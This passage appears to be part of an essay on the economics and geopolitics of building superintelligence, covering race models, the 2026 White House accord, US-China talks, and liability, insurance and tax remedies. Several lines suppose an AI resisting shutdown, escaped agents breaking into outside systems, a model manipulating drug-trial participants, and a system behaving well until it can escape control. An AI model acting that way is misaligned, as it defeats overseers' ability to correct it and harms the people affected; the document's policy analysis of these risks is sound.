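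Deterrence of this kind requires states to see what their rivals are doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is much harder than the strategy assumes. A missile silo is visible in satellite photographs, but an improvement in a training method may exist only in a few researchers' files. A state might overlook the decisive advance, or bomb a data centre doing nothing unusual. Sabotage may also only delay a project if its staff have kept a copy of the model elsewhere.

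A race would also damage the cooperation that might end it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing makes joint safety research much harder for the United States and China and encourages secrecy, which prevents a proper public debate about the risks. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes were probably nowhere near success, but the survey shows how many organisations might one day have to refrain from building such systems.

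### Wanting control and failing to get it

These arguments give states good reasons not to want an unlimited optimiser, and a defence ministry seems unlikely to order one. But a state could still cause a catastrophe by building a system it wrongly expects to control, and that possibility is enough to answer the argument from cost. In the race model, every team wants its AI to work and assigns a disaster a payoff of zero, yet five hostile teams with µ = 2 still cause one at least 60 per cent of the time.

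Militaries have misjudged their own weapons. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. The bomb's designers had an ample budget and every reason to predict the yield correctly. They expected about 6 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15 because a form of lithium they had thought inert took part in the reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

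That explosion was over in moments, and the designers could correct their calculations before the next test. A superintelligence that resisted being switched off might not allow a second attempt. Its owners might also ignore early signs of trouble, because shutting down the system would mean giving up the lead it provides.

The desire for control still reduces the danger. A government that takes the problem seriously will pay for tests and safeguards that a struggling company might skip, and it can delay if it is far enough ahead of its rivals. How much this helps depends on how hard a superintelligence is to control and how close those rivals are, and a larger budget does little to change either.

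### American and Chinese programmes

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has announced a project to build an uncontrolled superintelligence, but both treat advanced AI as a source of national power. Berg and Ho note that in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire an AGI its top recommendation. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. The mission, a Department of Energy programme that uses AI for scientific research, is much narrower than the programme the commission recommended.

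The American military mostly buys from private developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These sums are small for companies that spend billions, but with such contracts a military system could start from a model that customers have already paid for. An executive order of June 2026 aims to protect government and private computer systems, keep American technology from adversaries and "cultivate America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities", according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026).

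In 2017 China set a goal of becoming the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its armed forces expect AI to change how wars are fought. China is also trying to replace American chips with its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks China is probably many years behind. He has an interest in saying so, because his government is defending its limits on chip exports.

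### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on what his administration calls "super intelligence". It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House issued an executive order on the subject the same day, and the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) sums up the terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

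The accord now has deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By then the companies must also announce how they will check that their models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

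These checks address a real problem, since several developers' models broke into outside systems in 2026. An auditor might find a fault that a company had missed or preferred not to look for. But none of the commitments in the December announcement limits a system's capability, and a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding. Even a binding version would apply only to the companies, leaving the government free to build what it liked.

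### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September the two governments also began to discuss the risks. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, describes the planned talks as the first official ones devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry confirmed both steps and said it respected the American wording "super intelligence", though it kept using "artificial intelligence" itself.

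An incident channel could stop an accident from turning into a war. If an escaped American agent shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack unless Washington explained quickly. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the present relationship allows. He thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

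Bessent set out broader aims in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His reason was a fear of falling behind, which does not depend on whether the next system would make money.

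The US and China kept competing during the talks. Three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. China threatened to retaliate. The summit was warm and produced a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

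After the summit, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. If both keep to the agreement, it lowers the risk that an AI starts a war by mistake. It also suggests that neither leader wants a weapon that acts on its own. But the agreement covers the use of AI in military operations, not the development of more powerful systems. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

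## How the answer changes with the assumptions about incentives

Comparing costs with revenue leaves out Bessent's concern about what a rival might build. Adding rivals and harm to the calculation shows how much the cost argument depends on its assumptions.

### One formula for firms and states

Suppose a firm or a state is deciding whether to build a powerful system. Building costs C and brings a gain G with probability p. The system has probability q of causing a disaster that does harm H, but the builder counts only a share λ of that harm as its own loss. A rival builds a similar system with probability r. If the firm or state doesn't build but its rival does, it loses S, which could be customers or military security.

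If it builds, it can expect pG − C − qλH. If it abstains, it can expect −r(qλH + S), because the rival may expose it to the same disaster and also leave it behind. The difference is:

advantage of building = pG − C − (1 − r)qλH + rS

The builder goes ahead if the result is positive. The formula includes the factor (1 − r) because a disaster that the rival would have risked anyway gives the builder no reason to abstain.

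The formula assumes that the rival's system is equally risky, that two systems are no riskier than one, and that building always prevents being beaten. The last two assumptions make building look better than it is. For example, two systems that each had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster would together have a 9.75 per cent chance. The formula also treats building as a yes-or-no choice, whereas the firm in the C* model chose how much computing to buy.

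The table uses invented figures, with p = 0.1, q = 0.05, G = $800 billion and H = $10,000 billion. The expected gain (pG) is therefore $80 billion, and the expected harm (qH) is $500 billion.

| Builder | C | λ | r | S | Advantage of building | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that ignores harm and rivals, expensive system | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −20 | Abstain |
| Same firm, cheaper system | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +30 | Build |
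| Firm that counts a tenth of the harm | 50 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −20 | Abstain |
| Same firm with a likely rival | 50 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | +20 | Build |
| State with a likely rival | 100 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 100 | +50 | Build |
| Same state without a rival | 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 100 | −70 | Abstain |

The argument from cost applies to the firm with the expensive system, and its conclusion changes once the cost drops below $80 billion. The firm with the cheaper system abstains if it counts more than 6 per cent of the harm, but that threshold rises to 30 per cent if a rival is likely to build. Since S is zero, the firm loses nothing by being beaten, and it builds only because the disaster may happen anyway. Even a firm that counted all the harm would build if it thought a rival 95 per cent likely to do so.

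The state pays as much as the firm with the expensive system and has the same expected gain, so neither can expect to profit from building. The state still builds whenever it puts the chance of a rival above 47 per cent, because it fears being beaten.

A firm can have a large S too. Growiec (2024) argues in *Existential Risk from Transformative AI* that the first firm to automate all economically useful work could take over almost any market. It would also impose its own preferences on humanity's future by choosing the system's goals. He concludes that laboratories may keep racing even when they expect the result to be unfriendly to people.

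He also points to the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several parties decides the outcome for all of them. If the firm that counts a tenth of the harm expects no rival, it builds when it puts the chance of disaster below 3 per cent. If ten such firms have estimates ranging from 2 to 12 per cent, at least one builds, even if the true chance is 5 per cent.

### What a catastrophe costs a firm and everyone else

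$10 trillion is a low estimate of the harm from a catastrophe that kills a large part of the population. The economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, the deaths of all 340 million or so Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. A firm worth $1.5 trillion can lose less than a two-thousandth of that, not counting its owners' own lives.

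A 5 per cent chance of losing the whole company would still cost such a firm's owners $75 billion on average, enough to deter them from a project with an expected profit of $30 billion. A 1 per cent chance would cost them $15 billion, so they would go ahead, although the expected loss to the country would be $34 trillion. Either risk would cost the owners of a $10 billion start-up at most $500 million on average, and the investors Miller describes would deduct nothing for the risk of extinction.

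Jones takes it for granted that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend on making it safer. To remove a 1 per cent risk of death, an American whose life is worth $10 million should be willing to pay $100,000, more than the country's yearly output per person. But money may not remove the risk, so his model includes the effect of spending:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax)

Here δ₀ is the risk of extinction if nobody spends anything on safety, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, x is the amount spent and a is how well the spending works. In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a number of years, after which extinction either happens or doesn't.

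In his main case, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's output on safety would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. This calculation counts only people alive today, and giving weight to one future generation of the same size raises the best spending rate to 29.5 per cent.

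Nobody knows the true values of these assumptions, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent of output, which for the United States would be about $2.3 trillion a year, more than twice what the AI industry now spends on capital. But in 33.1 per cent of the simulations the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. It would also be zero in his main case if the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

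A firm may refuse to pay for a precaution even when it is clearly worthwhile for society as a whole. Suppose a firm with the cheaper system and no rival counts only 5 per cent of the harm from a disaster as its own loss, and a $20 billion precaution would halve the chance of that disaster. The precaution prevents $250 billion of expected harm but saves the firm only $12.5 billion, so the firm builds the system without it.

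Whether to build at all is the subject of Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a planner who cares about everyone and compares two futures. In one, people stay in charge and the economy grows by 1.75 per cent a year. In the other, AI takes over and the economy grows by, say, 30 per cent a year, unless the system has the wrong goals and everyone dies at once. If W₀ is the welfare of the first future, W₁ that of the second when all goes well, and extinction counts as zero, the planner is indifferent when the chance of extinction is:

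d = 1 − W₀/W₁

The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number θ:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

When θ is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption and rises without limit. When θ is 1.5, utility can never exceed 2, so even endless growth adds little for people who are already well off. The table assumes the planner discounts the future by 3 per cent a year.

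| θ | Largest chance of immediate extinction the planner accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner consider θ = 1.5 realistic. Their figure of 0.28 per cent also depends on how they measure consumption, as a multiple of what a person needs to survive. The three results are consistent only if people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would mean an American could survive on roughly a dollar a year. With a multiple of 100, the same equations give about 6 per cent for θ = 1.5. That is over twenty times as high, but still below the 10 to 25 per cent chance of doom that Growiec and Prettner say heads of leading AI companies have mentioned in interviews.

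Growiec and Prettner also doubt that anyone like this planner will make the decision. A few political leaders or chief executives probably will, and Growiec and Prettner think the careers of such people suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. A θ of 1 or less partly represents their influence. Yet even with θ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year to avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. The figure is so high because extinction would end an economy that would otherwise grow by 30 per cent a year for ever.

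### Making builders pay for harm

A government could try to make dangerous systems unprofitable. The most direct way is liability, which raises λ by making a builder compensate its victims. Liability also removes the factor (1 − r), because a court makes a firm pay for the harm its own system did, whatever a rival might have done. If the firm with a likely rival had to pay for a tenth of the harm, its advantage would fall from +20 to −20 and it would abstain.

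American law does much less than this. The common law of torts, the rules on injury that judges have developed case by case, still largely governs the development of advanced AI, according to Ramakrishnan's 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Victims' main claim is negligence, which requires them to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A developer that ran all the standard safety tests would probably not have to pay, even if it knew the tests might not be enough.

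In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability instead. Developers of advanced AI would pay for the harm it causes however careful they were, just as someone who keeps a tiger pays for its bites. But a developer still can't pay in full for a catastrophe that bankrupts it.

He therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages when a system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. In his example, an AI running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The developer would pay for those injuries and for having risked something far worse.

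This depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. Suppose a firm and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion a case. With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, courts could spread damages for a harm of $10 trillion, the whole of H in the table, across those cases. At a 5 per cent chance of disaster, the firm would expect about fifty cases and $500 billion in damages, so it would not build. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, it would expect to pay $5 billion, and the firm with the cheaper system would still be $25 billion ahead.

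A system clever enough to be dangerous might cause few near misses, because it could behave well until it had a real chance to escape control. Firms might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without making a large one less likely, as Weil concedes in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He wants damages to depend heavily on whether preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk, which courts would have to estimate for a catastrophe that has never happened.

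Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the better basis for the law, but he would make it easier to prove. If a model behaves much as a criminal would, he thinks a jury should hear the case without further proof of carelessness. That could help the owners of computers that AI agents break into. But he warns that any form of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new dangers, because an internal report about a flaw could become a plaintiff's best evidence. He therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work before anything goes wrong.

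### Compulsory insurance

Insurance turns a possible future bill into a premium the firm pays now, so it raises C. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a version of Weil's plan in which the required cover grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. The premium alone would not deter many builders. Cover of $100 billion against a 5 per cent risk should cost about $5 billion, which would reduce the advantage of the cheaper system from +30 to +25.

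Insurers can have a larger effect through the conditions they set. They can inspect a laboratory, insist on safeguards and refuse to cover a reckless project, and where cover is compulsory, a refusal stops the project. But insurance also makes a firm less careful, because somebody else pays for its accidents. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout collects examples in which insurers reduced harm overall and others in which they underpriced risks or encouraged box-ticking. He thinks they could do real good in advanced AI, but only under a narrow law that covers catastrophes and encourages a specialised insurer. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has a commercial interest.

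Both Trout and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) favour a mutual, an insurer that the AI companies would own together. Each company would pay towards the others' disasters, which would give it a reason to report a careless rival. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. The bonds could raise far more money than insurers have.

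Investors in catastrophe bonds, however, would accept far too little interest for insuring against extinction, because they would be dead if it happened and so would have nothing more to lose. A mutual has a different problem, because the companies that own it could not pay for a $3,400 trillion catastrophe even if they sold everything.

### Fines and audits

A regulator can fine a firm for breaking a rule before anyone is hurt, so a fine doesn't depend on courts surviving a catastrophe. It raises C by its size multiplied by the chance of being caught. This expected fine would have to exceed $30 billion to deter the firm with the cheaper system. If inspectors detect half of violations, the fine itself would have to exceed $60 billion.

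Existing fines are much smaller. A California law that took effect in January 2026 caps fines for developers of the most advanced models at $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide yearly turnover from August 2026. For OpenAI, which forecasts revenue of $36 billion for 2026, the maximum would be about $1.1 billion. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the European market, which is a greater threat than the fine because it would reduce G.

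Audits mainly reduce q by finding faults the developer missed. They add little to C, so they make a dangerous system unprofitable only if a bad report leads to a fine, a refusal of insurance or a ban. Auditors are due to check American companies under the White House accord, but no law attaches such consequences to their reports.

### Taxes on computing

Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax the chips that AI runs on and spend the revenue on safety research. The tax would raise C for every builder it covers, and the research would reduce q. Weil (2024) explains in *The limits of liability* that safety research needs public money even under strict liability, because rivals can copy a good safety idea and the firm that paid for it gets only part of the benefit. He suggests prizes and subsidies.

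Suppose computing accounts for $40 billion of the $50 billion that the cheaper system costs. A tax of just over 75 per cent on computing would make the firm abstain. If all costs fell to a fifth the following year, the same system would need $8 billion of computing, and the tax would have to exceed 875 per cent. A lower tax could still make systems smaller. In the C* model, a 10 per cent tax reduces the computing a firm buys by 17 per cent when β = 0.5 and by 61 per cent when β = 0.9.

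Such a tax falls equally on a weather agency's climate model and on a system that could cause a catastrophe, and it doesn't cover computing that a system acquires without paying. Developers could also avoid it by moving abroad, as Weil expects some to do under strict liability. He suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's liability judgments, since a victim can't collect from a foreign developer with no local assets.

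### Why a state is harder to deter

A government that taxes its own computing gets the money back. It is unlikely to fine itself, and the European Union's AI Act exempts systems built solely for military use. Many governments also cannot be sued without their consent, and Weil doubts that liability would sway officials even then, because they respond more to politics than to costs. The same limits apply to a private laboratory that its government takes over.

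With the figures in the table, the state's advantage from building is 150r − 70, where r is the chance that a rival builds, so r matters more than any cost. If an agreement lowered r from 0.8 to 0.4, the advantage would fall from +50 to −10 and the state would abstain. Strict rules for one country's firms might have a similar effect on another country's leaders, but only if those leaders could check that the rules also bound the first country's army.
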